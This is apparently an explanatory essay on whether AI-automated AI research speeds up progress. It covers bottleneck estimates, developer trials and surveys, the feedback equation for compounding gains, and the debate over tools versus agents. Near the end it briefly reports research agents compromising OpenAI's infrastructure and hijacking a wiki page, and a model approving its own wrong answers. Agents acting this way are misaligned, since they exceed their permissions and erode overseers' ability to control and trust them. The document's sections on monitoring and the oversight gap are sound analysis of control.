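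The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, and calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89. A value below 1 indicates complements rather than substitutes, but 0.89 is not statistically distinguishable from 1. The second model's estimate is near or below zero in every check.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls these findings inconclusive and proposes better ways to measure the elasticity. A company could randomly give its teams different amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. Running the experiment with AI agents instead of people would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling the researchers adds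 almost nothing while doubling both nearly doubles progress, compute is the bottleneck.

How much faster tasks speed up AI progress depends heavily on how far researchers can trust small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a company that can extrapolate accurately from tests a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many as it could at full size. If AI improves that ability, it eases the compute bottleneck. GovAI lists this among several ways around a shortage of compute, along with cheaper experiments, approaches that rely less on compute, and improvements that need no experiments at all. However, small tests would have underestimated the transformer, so extrapolating from them can mislead.

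Better choice of experiments would also help. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the best model needed less than half the computing time of the best human attempts. They argue that forecasts should count better choice of experiments as a second way for AI to speed up research. They caution that each of their problems ran on a single chip and could be scored quickly and fairly precisely, whereas companies run many much larger experiments at once.

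### Training runs, data and environments

Some steps take time even when researchers have plenty of ideas. In a training run, each change to the weights depends on the one before, so the changes must happen in order. For example, DeepSeek's V3 needed 2.8 million chip-hours, which is about 58 days on 2,000 chips. On 20,000 chips, the run would take under six days if the work divided perfectly, but it would take longer in practice because the chips must constantly exchange results.

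Suppose a company spends four months on research for each new model and two months on the final training run. If research becomes 4.6 times as fast and the training run still takes two months, the cycle shortens from 6 months to 2.9, so new models appear about twice as often. Even if research took no time, the two-month training run would limit new models to three times the original rate.

A company can avoid part of this delay by working on the next model while the current one trains, or by improving a finished model through post-training. If a better algorithm cuts the compute needed by two-thirds, the company can use the savings to shorten the run instead of training a larger model. But the next project may depend on information that only the finished run can provide, such as whether a promising change still works at full size.

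Final runs may also be a smaller part of the problem than experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and similar estimates for Chinese companies. The press report that Whitfill and Wu used gives a very different picture, though the two may define research compute differently. If most chips already go to experiments, a shortage of chips will slow the search for better methods well before any final run begins.

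Models also need training data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that better filtering of web text may be a one-time gain, while developers can more easily expand the supply of post-training data. AI already helps generate reinforcement learning environments, but checking their graders creates more work for people. Some researchers doubt that data will be a bottleneck, because better algorithms get more out of the same data. Outsiders have very few estimates of what AI companies spend on data.

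A lack of data may limit other kinds of progress more than it limits AI research. Toner and colleagues note that AI companies have plenty of records of their own research but far fewer of the detailed, practical work done in other industries. A company might fully automate AI development and still need a lot of new data before its systems could run a factory or a hospital.

### What developers gained in controlled trials

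The most rigorous measurements come from METR's trials with software developers, though the first trial is now mainly of historical interest. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in early 2025, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When developers used AI, they mostly worked in a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

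In the trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. That gap is a good reason to be careful with every later survey, though the tools in the trial were far weaker than those of late 2026.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

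METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks AI helps with most. A lower pay rate probably also discouraged people from joining, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than measured, but cannot say by how much.

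### What researchers report about themselves

Surveys avoid the problem of finding people willing to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median reported speedup was 3x, while the median for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x across three versions of the question. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but the display may add little to the project's value.

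METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, possibly because they knew how far developers had overestimated their speed in the first trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample also may not be representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

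Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that with Claude Mythos Preview they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI. The question concerned the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. Anthropic still thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully and developers are known to overestimate such gains. But it considers it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

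The Redwood Research post offers a more sceptical guess, made with low confidence, that AI helped Anthropic's staff only as much as working about 1.55 times as fast would have. It suggests that well-informed employees would probably give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Kwa's estimate, made a few months later from code output, falls between the two.

### From productive staff to faster progress

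Redwood Research also offers a simple way to convert a gain in labour into a gain in AI progress. If research staff work X times as fast and research compute stays the same, research speeds up by about X^0.55. Only about two-thirds of AI progress comes from this research, and the rest comes from larger training runs, which continue at their usual pace. The overall speed-up is then

(2/3) × X^0.55 + 1/3.

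The table applies this formula to three estimates of the gain in labour.

| Estimate of the gain in labour | Labour | Research | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55× | 1.27× | 1.18× |
| Kwa, if new code is as useful as old | 2.83× | 1.77× | 1.51× |
| Median answer in Anthropic's poll | 4× | 2.15× | 1.75× |

Even on the highest estimate, AI progress does not quite double in speed, but the results depend considerably on the exponent. Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, and across that range the value in the last row varies from about 1.3 to 2.1.

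In its April 2026 system card for the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic similarly wrote that faster individual tasks do not speed up research by the same amount, partly because promising ideas need compute to be tested at scale. It estimated that AI had made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would require productivity gains roughly ten times larger than those its staff reported.

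The second estimate is surprising. Ten times the reported gain would be like staff working 40 times as fast. Under Redwood Research's formula, that would make progress about five times as fast, though the formula is less reliable for such large changes. A low elasticity could explain the difference. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, four times the labour gives 1.6 times the research, and 40 times the labour gives 1.95 times. These results are close to what Anthropic describes, but other explanations are possible because Anthropic has not published its calculation.

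Anthropic's models' scores on a broad index of capability had recently been rising between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the trend. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, with little help from the AI models of the time. It keeps the details secret, so the public cannot check this conclusion. Staff had also made several early claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research advance by itself. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified.

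Anthropic's overall assessment has not changed with later models. It judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI, and wrote that Claude Fable 5.1's effect on the pace of internal research was in line with current trends. Anthropic is judging its own products, but its estimate for Mythos Preview is compatible with outsiders' calculations. The evidence from the first half of 2026 suggests that AI was noticeably speeding up progress at the leading companies, perhaps by a fifth to a half, but probably not doubling its pace.

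### Why experts disagree about bottlenecks

Experts expect very different things to happen next. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a day-and-a-half workshop with specialists from AI companies, universities, government and civil society. In their report on the workshop, which CSET published in January 2026, Toner and colleagues found that participants kept talking past each other because they had different views of how automation works. The report describes four of these views.

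In the first scenario, AI takes over more and more research, and each advance helps remove the next obstacle. The gain in productivity grows from 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. The second scenario begins the same way, but research becomes so much harder that capabilities level off even though AI does most of the work. The third follows Amdahl's law, so a few tasks that AI cannot do limit how fast research can go overall. In the fourth, which the report calls the expanding pie, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

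The best argument for rapid acceleration is that apparent bottlenecks may be temporary. At the time of the workshop, AI models were bad at operating a computer with a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while others could blame poor software tools and expect performance to catch up as soon as the tools improved. If most obstacles are temporary, faster research will also remove them faster, and the slow 20% in the Amdahl example will shrink.

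The best argument on the other side is that the tasks AI has taken over so far are unusually easy to describe and check. Rapid progress on them may only bring companies sooner to the remaining tasks, which are hard to specify and where progress could be much slower. Agents did well when somebody supplied a score but poorly when they had to choose their own methods and measures, which supports this view. The rapid improvement in how models design experiments fits the optimists' view better.

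Anthropic's experience also fits more than one picture. Amdahl's law predicts its bottleneck in human code review, though automated review may shrink that bottleneck. Its surplus of new ideas is closer to the expanding pie, because people now have to spend time choosing among them.

Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the argument in advance, because each side can explain away contrary evidence. They suggest watching how companies divide their spending between staff, agents and compute, and whether people still have to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones. They think the most informative evidence would be AI's progress in setting research directions and leading large projects, but warn that there may be little sign of it until shortly before full automation.

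## Whether improvements compound

If AI systems did every task in AI research, no human step would hold up the others. Progress would speed up at once, because an enormous automated workforce would replace a few thousand people. But it might not keep speeding up. Each improvement would let the automated workforce do more research but leave fewer easy improvements to find, and full automation doesn't determine which effect is stronger.

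### The feedback equation

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for these two effects. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, and let R be research input, measured in researchers or their AI equivalents. Apart from a constant, the growth rate of A is

R^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Most models assume a lower value, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, once efficiency has risen fourfold, the same researchers improve it at half the original rate.

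While people do the research, R rises only when somebody hires more of them. GovAI works out what changes under full automation on fixed hardware. If a better algorithm halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, the company can run twice as many of them, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to

A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β).

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Growth accelerates when r is above 1 because a doubling of research then more than doubles efficiency, and the larger workforce can more than supply the extra research that the next doubling requires.

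Take β = 0.5 as an example. If λ is 0.6, r is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. The next doubling then takes about 93% as long as the last. Even infinitely many doublings take a finite time, which in units of the first doubling is

1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 15.

If λ is 0.4, then r is 0.8. Efficiency still grows without limit, but each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before.

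These two cases would be hard to tell apart at first. A thousandfold gain requires ten doublings, which together take 7.5 times as long as the first doubling in the fast case and about 14 times as long in the slow one.

In the slow case, an r below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but progress could still be very fast at first and continue a long way before it slows. GovAI estimates that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's. If automation multiplied research input by only a thousand, then at λ = 0.4 the growth rate would rise about sixteenfold, and efficiency would have to increase a trillionfold before growth fell back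 to its old rate. Nobody has tested the equation over anything like that range, so the trillionfold figure is unreliable.

### Why the fast case would stop

Taken literally, the first example ends with infinite efficiency. GovAI estimates that software improvements alone have recently doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling took that long, efficiency would become infinite in less than six years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field believes this would really happen, and examines what would prevent it.

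The equation assumes that an improvement speeds up further research the moment it exists. In practice, a company has to train, test and install a better system before using it. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of improvements fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so efficiency stays finite however large the improvements are. But even small gains can add up to infinity within a finite period if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

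In the fast example, each doubling after the first thirty would take about 17 days, yet GovAI notes that training a frontier model can take three months or more. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) argue that feedback could overcome obstacles like this, because better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient and could keep making the runs shorter. Ord accepts that training runs could get much shorter but thinks it very unlikely that they could shrink towards nothing. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while the loop got shorter, continue at a fast but constant rate once the loop could shrink no further, and finally level off.

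Growth would level off because λ and β would not stay constant. The work any algorithm can get out of a given chip is limited, so r must eventually fall below 1. Nobody knows how far away that is. Ord adds that progress could stop well short of the physical limits, for instance because the training data lacks information that the systems would need. Shortages of compute for experiments, which the equation leaves out, could also stop the acceleration early.

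### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from past growth rates. If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI estimates that efficiency at a fixed set of tasks has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The natural logarithms of the unrounded figures are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

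Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates of r. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used the history of computer chess to estimate a value below 1. At Forethought, Eth and Davidson gave a range for AI software in general, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) estimated r for computer vision in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) then studied several fields for Epoch AI.

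| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency at fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

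The ranges are not strictly comparable, because they express different degrees of confidence. Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The estimate for language models is the most relevant and the most favourable to acceleration, though it is based on a period when companies were rapidly buying chips. Together, the estimates suggest that acceleration after full automation is somewhat more likely than not, if the equation holds and nothing else prevents it.

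GovAI uses Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly growth would accelerate. Averaged across three fields, those results give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

But a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas most models assume they would make it less than twice as fast. The timing depends on the difference between λ and β, so knowing their ratio, r, isn't enough to predict it. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take twice as long, about 32 months.

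### Why the estimates are so uncertain

The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency has been growing. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and growth accelerated in 49% of them. He cautions that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The outcome depended mostly on the rate of efficiency progress. Growth never accelerated in simulations where that rate was in the slowest fifth of its range, but it did in 85% of those where the rate was in the fastest fifth.

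The table below shows how much the choice of measure matters. The last column divides the logarithm of each yearly gain by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth. The first four rows use measures he combined, and the fifth uses Epoch AI's best guess for all software progress.

| What the measure covers | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run open models at a fixed score in science | 3.2× | 1.4 |
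| Compute to pretrain a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7× | 1.2 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2.5× | 1.1 |
| Only those design changes that help equally at every scale | 1.1× | 0.1 |
| All software progress, including post-training | 10× | 2.7 |

Epoch AI's likely range, from 2 to 50 times a year, would put r between 0.8 and 4.5. The very low figure in the fourth row comes from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, in which most of the gain depended on training ever larger models. If that finding is right, estimates based on the past are too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because they include gains that needed more compute as well as researchers' work.

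It is also unclear what A should measure. How efficiently a model runs determines how many AI researchers a company can employ, but most estimates of r use training efficiency. GovAI has to assume that more capable models add to the research workforce in proportion to the gain in training efficiency, and calls that assumption questionable. The assumption might be too pessimistic, since many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace an outstanding one. Most estimates also leave out gains from post-training and better scaffolds, which would raise r.

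Research input is also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill measured it by the number of different authors who published papers in a field. But language models have benefited from work on computer vision, mathematics and chips, much of it by people who never published on language. Leaving those people out makes the estimate of r too high if their number grew faster than the number of authors counted, and too low if it grew more slowly.

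Ord shows that even with better data, measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out a lasting explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, because growth that is weak at one stage may strengthen later. He still counts evidence of returns above the threshold in favour of acceleration.

### How many researchers can work at once

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, that there is a limit to how fast progress can go, however many researchers work on it. The standard equation has no such limit. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, for example. They would have to find, install and test possible improvements, usually several times over, and some of these steps must wait for others.

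Extra chips let an AI company run more experiments at once, but they can't shorten each training run indefinitely. A million AI researchers would also need a million useful things to do, and copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell therefore adds a second limit, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. The amount of useful research at any moment depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of using them together. Automation would probably raise this second limit greatly at first, because new copies of a model need no training and can share everything they know. After that, the limit would rise only as fast as research improves the technology.

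If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation may lift the growth rate to a new level without making it climb indefinitely. So in Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Many estimates of r are close to 1, so this considerably weakens the case for acceleration.

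Trammell does not estimate how fast the limit rises. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. At some group size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work, and researchers could then measure how much that size increases with better coordination.

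### Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's objection

Philosophers had debated the same condition without estimating it. Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. This corresponds to r = 1 in the feedback equation, which means that efficiency grows by the same percentage in every period. Chalmers's argument does not need a higher r, because it requires only that the gains do not die away.

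In his example of how the thesis might fail, gains halve in each generation. This is much harsher than an r slightly below 1, because the total gain soon approaches a ceiling. With λ = 0.4, efficiency grows more and more slowly but has no ceiling. Ord points out that this results from the equation's simple form, and that other equations with diminishing returns do level off.

"Proportionate" also has no clear meaning until somebody chooses a scale for intelligence. For example, computer chess players have improved roughly in a straight line on the usual Elo scale, but that scale is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, on which the same improvement is exponential. Software efficiency avoids this problem because it has natural units, but Ord observes that the equation then describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence.

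The philosopher David Thorstad made the best-known case against the thesis in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One of his main objections is that ideas get harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Each further gain then takes more effort, and a self-improving system would face the same difficulty. He also regards long periods of accelerating growth as a strong claim that needs equally strong evidence. Genewein and colleagues cite him on this point and expect frictions to slow such growth into an S-shaped curve well before it becomes infinite.

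The usual example of ideas getting harder to find comes from computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research input doubled about four times over the four decades studied, while chip density doubled about twenty times. This suggests an r of around 5, so the rise in researchers doesn't show that r was below 1. The figure for labour alone would be lower, because the paper measured research by spending, which GovAI notes includes equipment. Still, each doubling of effort can produce several doublings of output even as discoveries get much harder.

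Thorstad's objection therefore establishes only that β is above zero, which the feedback equation already assumes. To show that growth would slow down, he would also have to show that β is larger than λ, and the estimates for AI don't show whether it is. His point about the burden of proof is stronger, because a few years of noisy data can't support a forecast of acceleration across many orders of magnitude. But an acceleration need not continue that far to be dangerous or transformative. GovAI's tenfold increase in speed takes about eight and a half doublings of efficiency, or roughly a 360-fold gain.

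### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's June 2026 essay describes three ways that AI development might go. In the first, progress stalls because research judgement does not improve with scale, or because the world can't supply enough chips and electricity. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, since none of the capabilities it measures has yet shown signs of levelling off. Such a stall would require a hard limit on current methods or on supplies, because with an r below 1 progress would still continue, though at a falling rate.

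Anthropic thinks AI development is probably heading toward the second scenario, in which AI does most of the work, people still choose the directions and judge the results, and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third scenario, AI systems build their own successors. The pace then depends on the supply of compute and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods, so the feedback equation describes this scenario.

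Anthropic thinks the evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even without good research judgement from Claude, because each person can steer much more work than before. But if people must go on doing a fixed share of the research, the gain has a ceiling. In Tadepalli's model, when AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited compute, research output can be at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

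times what people would produce alone, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If people keep 5% of the tasks, the ceiling is 20 times at σ = 0 and about 2,200 times at the value that Tadepalli prefers, 0.61. Output can be very high under such a ceiling, but it can't go on compounding unless the human share keeps shrinking.

Tadepalli estimates that the human share of research work is shrinking fast enough for improvements to compound. He uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. On his assumptions, each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. He treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard. But a person may decide within an hour whether to fund a large training run, and agents do worse at such decisions than at many tasks that take days. The human share may therefore shrink much more slowly than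 the time horizons suggest.

Forecasts about the third scenario often concern only when it will begin. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, sees an over 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Even if he is right, whether successors then arrive faster and faster will depend on r. Scientific American reports that sceptics see such statements as business strategy, since Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing days before it published the essay.

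### Whether the equation repeats the fault Drexler found

The feedback equation represents all of AI research with one input, one output and two exponents. It has no separate terms for preparing data, repairing failed runs or deciding which results to trust, because its production function combines all of this work in R^λ. Drexler made a similar complaint about the classic AGI model, which he said hides this work inside an agent.

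The equation avoids part of the fault. It does not require a single agent to do the research, so R could equally stand for Drexler's collection of services. It also does not depend on an unexplained breakthrough. Most importantly, people who use it try to measure r, and some of their estimates are below 1.

The details it hides still matter, because the past values of λ and β describe research done by people with growing supplies of chips. After full automation, λ and β would describe research done by millions of copies of a few models on fixed hardware. These models would probably be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so the overall returns could be quite different. The step from A to R also assumes that running more copies of a system provides more of everything research needs, including judgement. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer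 science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His own model divides research into tasks, and the division changes the result. Growth accelerates only if AI both gets more work out of each chip (efficiency) and takes over the remaining tasks (capability) fast enough. Efficiency improved fast enough in 56% of his simulations, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. A model that included only efficiency would have made acceleration look more likely. Dividing the tasks further, or adding the compute that experiments need, could change the result again.

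The single equation is a reasonable way to show that full automation could lead to acceleration and to identify what that would require. It is much less useful for predicting dates, because timing depends on details it averages away, such as how long a training run takes and which task AI learns last.

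## Whether the loop needs a self-directed agent, and who checks it

The feedback equation applies equally to a company and to a single agent, but controlling them is very different. A company can inspect the work after each step and refuse to go on, whereas a single agent that rewrites itself might never give anyone that chance. Drexler thought that developers had little reason to build such an agent, and that people could stay in charge of automated research without slowing it down.

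### Why a general agent might be unnecessary

Drexler considered two reasons to expect general, self-directed agents. The first is that self-improvement might produce them almost unavoidably. He answers with the services model, in which many separate systems improve the technology together. The second is that such agents might be so valuable that nobody could resist building them. He answers that people want particular things done, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single job needs every ability. A developer who can build a new system on request can therefore cover the full range of tasks without one system that does them all.

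He also saw practical advantages in keeping the steps apart. Developers can test a component and then reuse it unchanged, or limit its information and memory. They can use one system to look for flaws in another's proposal, and optimise each component so strongly for its job that it has no spare capacity for planning to take over the world.

This claim is about what automated research needs, not about whether general agents will ever exist. Services that can build any AI system can also build general agents, and Drexler expected somebody to do so unless others actively prevented it. He saw no clear line between a safe service and an unsafe agent.

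### Why agents might win anyway

In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outperform more passive systems. The essay responds to a proposal for "tool AI" by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best action and displays it, leaving a person to decide whether to take it, while an agent takes the action itself. Karnofsky thought tools could be extraordinarily useful and much safer than agents.

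Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, the program can at most double its speed while that person stays involved. The person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked from the computer's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

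The argument that matters more for AI research is that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the point between 0 and 1 where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". With randomly chosen examples, it needs roughly 1,000 to find the point to within 0.001. If it always picks the middle of the remaining range as its next example, it halves the range each time and needs only ten. For an allowed error of ε, the number of examples falls from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε).

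Few real problems are this neat, but Gwern finds similar gains throughout AI development, in choosing training data, deciding how long to compute on a hard question, designing networks and running experiments. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions missing from the human games.

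Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so can do anything a tool can do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help, which is a demanding condition in research. The agents in the Princeton-led shadow evaluations could choose their own data, measures and stopping point, and used this freedom badly. Gwern also grants that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

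Gwern and Drexler disagree less than it seems, because they mean different things by "agent". Gwern counts a network's choice of which part of its input to concentrate on as an action, so by his definition every transformer is slightly agent-like. Drexler objects to a general system that modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the world, but the services he describes include agents with limited tasks. If a program chooses its own experiments within a fixed budget, Gwern would call it an agent and Drexler would call it a service. They still disagree about how much people will let AI systems do without approval, and how broad those systems will be.

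### What developers have built

Gwern was right that developers would want AI to act and not just advise. Agents at the leading companies repair failed training runs themselves, whereas a tool in Karnofsky's sense would suggest each repair and wait for someone to make it. Some evidence also suggests that agents get better results when they can choose what to do. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on weak supervisors, agents did worse when people prescribed their steps than when they could plan their own experiments.

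Drexler was right that the loop would run through an organisation. At OpenAI, people set priorities and decide which results to pursue. AISI's November primer describes the same arrangement at AI companies generally, although in some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. No agent at these companies carries out the whole process. But Drexler expected specialised systems, whereas developers use one general model for many research tasks.

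It is harder to say how long the arrangement will last. Gwern expected competition to push people out once they slowed the work more than they improved it. People at OpenAI still had to step in during most of the longer tasks that agents completed, so they evidently still improve the work. If agents stop needing that help, the pressure to remove people will grow.

### Whether there is a "self"

AI companies now use existing models to help build new ones. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said at the launch of GPT-5 that it "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", in which the previous model helps generate training data for its successor. In such a loop, the company trains a new network partly on the older model's output, and the older model stays the same.

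The "self" in "self-improvement" is more accurate for programs like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edit their own scaffolds. It can also refer loosely to a company or a family of models. Anthropic uses Claude to improve Claude, as a toolmaker uses its lathes to make better lathes. Neither case requires an agent that wants to improve itself.

If copies of one model write the training tasks, grade the attempts and review the code, a mistake that the model cannot detect may pass through all three stages and into its successor. AISI notes that as AI systems do more of the work, each generation has more influence on the next.

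Drexler wanted independent AI systems to check one another. He mentioned a worry that very capable general agents would share so much knowledge and reasoning that a second one would add no real check, and he thought diverse services would avoid this. Relying heavily on one general model recreates the problem, even though no agent is modifying itself. A model from another company may help, but outside judges can accept many of the same wrong answers, as they did with the model that learned to approve its own wrong answers.

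### Keeping people outside the loop

Drexler distinguished three kinds of human involvement. Participation means working inside the research process, which may have to wait for people. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching things like information flows, resource use and the abilities of new components, so people can intervene if something looks dangerous. He argued that guidance and monitoring can happen outside the research loop and need not delay it. A company under pressure to move fast could therefore give up participation and keep the other two.

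Drexler's argument relies on a distinction between basic research and applications. A new training method need not affect the outside world until somebody builds a product with it, so people do not have to approve every experiment. Applications do affect the world, but Drexler saw human direction as part of developing them, because a developer has to find out what people want.

Guidance avoids delay only if the research can continue while people decide. When OpenAI's staff assess whether a result justifies a larger run, that run has to wait. Suppose agents take ten days to run a round of experiments and people take one day to assess it. Assessment then takes up 9% of the cycle. If the agents speed up to one day, it takes up half. The company could let the agents start the next round before people decide, but that risks wasting compute on work that people later reject.

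Research is also less securely separated from the world than Drexler's argument requires. Research agents run code on real computers, sometimes with network access. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports evidence that a different group of the company's agents took over a German wiki page, and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns more generally that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Drexler said only that research loops need not affect the world directly, so these incidents do not refute him. But a company can rely on his argument only if someone builds and maintains the barriers that keep research separate.

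### What delegation requires

A company that delegates research needs enough review to keep up with the output. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Oversight here means both understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. A company may have the capacity for this and still not use it, because checking takes time and money.

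A simple calculation shows how the gap can open. Suppose agents produce N changes a day, and a share d of them contain a serious fault. People can review M changes and notice a share q of the faults in those they review. The number of faults that get through each day is

d(N − qM).

If 5% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of the faults in the changes they check, one fault gets through when agents make 100 changes and reviewers check them all. If agents make 300 changes and reviewers still check only 100, 11 faults get through, 10 of them in changes nobody checked. To bring the number back to one without more review, agents would have to make faults one-eleventh as often.

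Automation could make AI research easier to oversee. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers who no longer write code have more time for review, although they may spend it on making models more capable. Agents also leave detailed records, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. Better agents may make fewer mistakes, and AI can help review their work.

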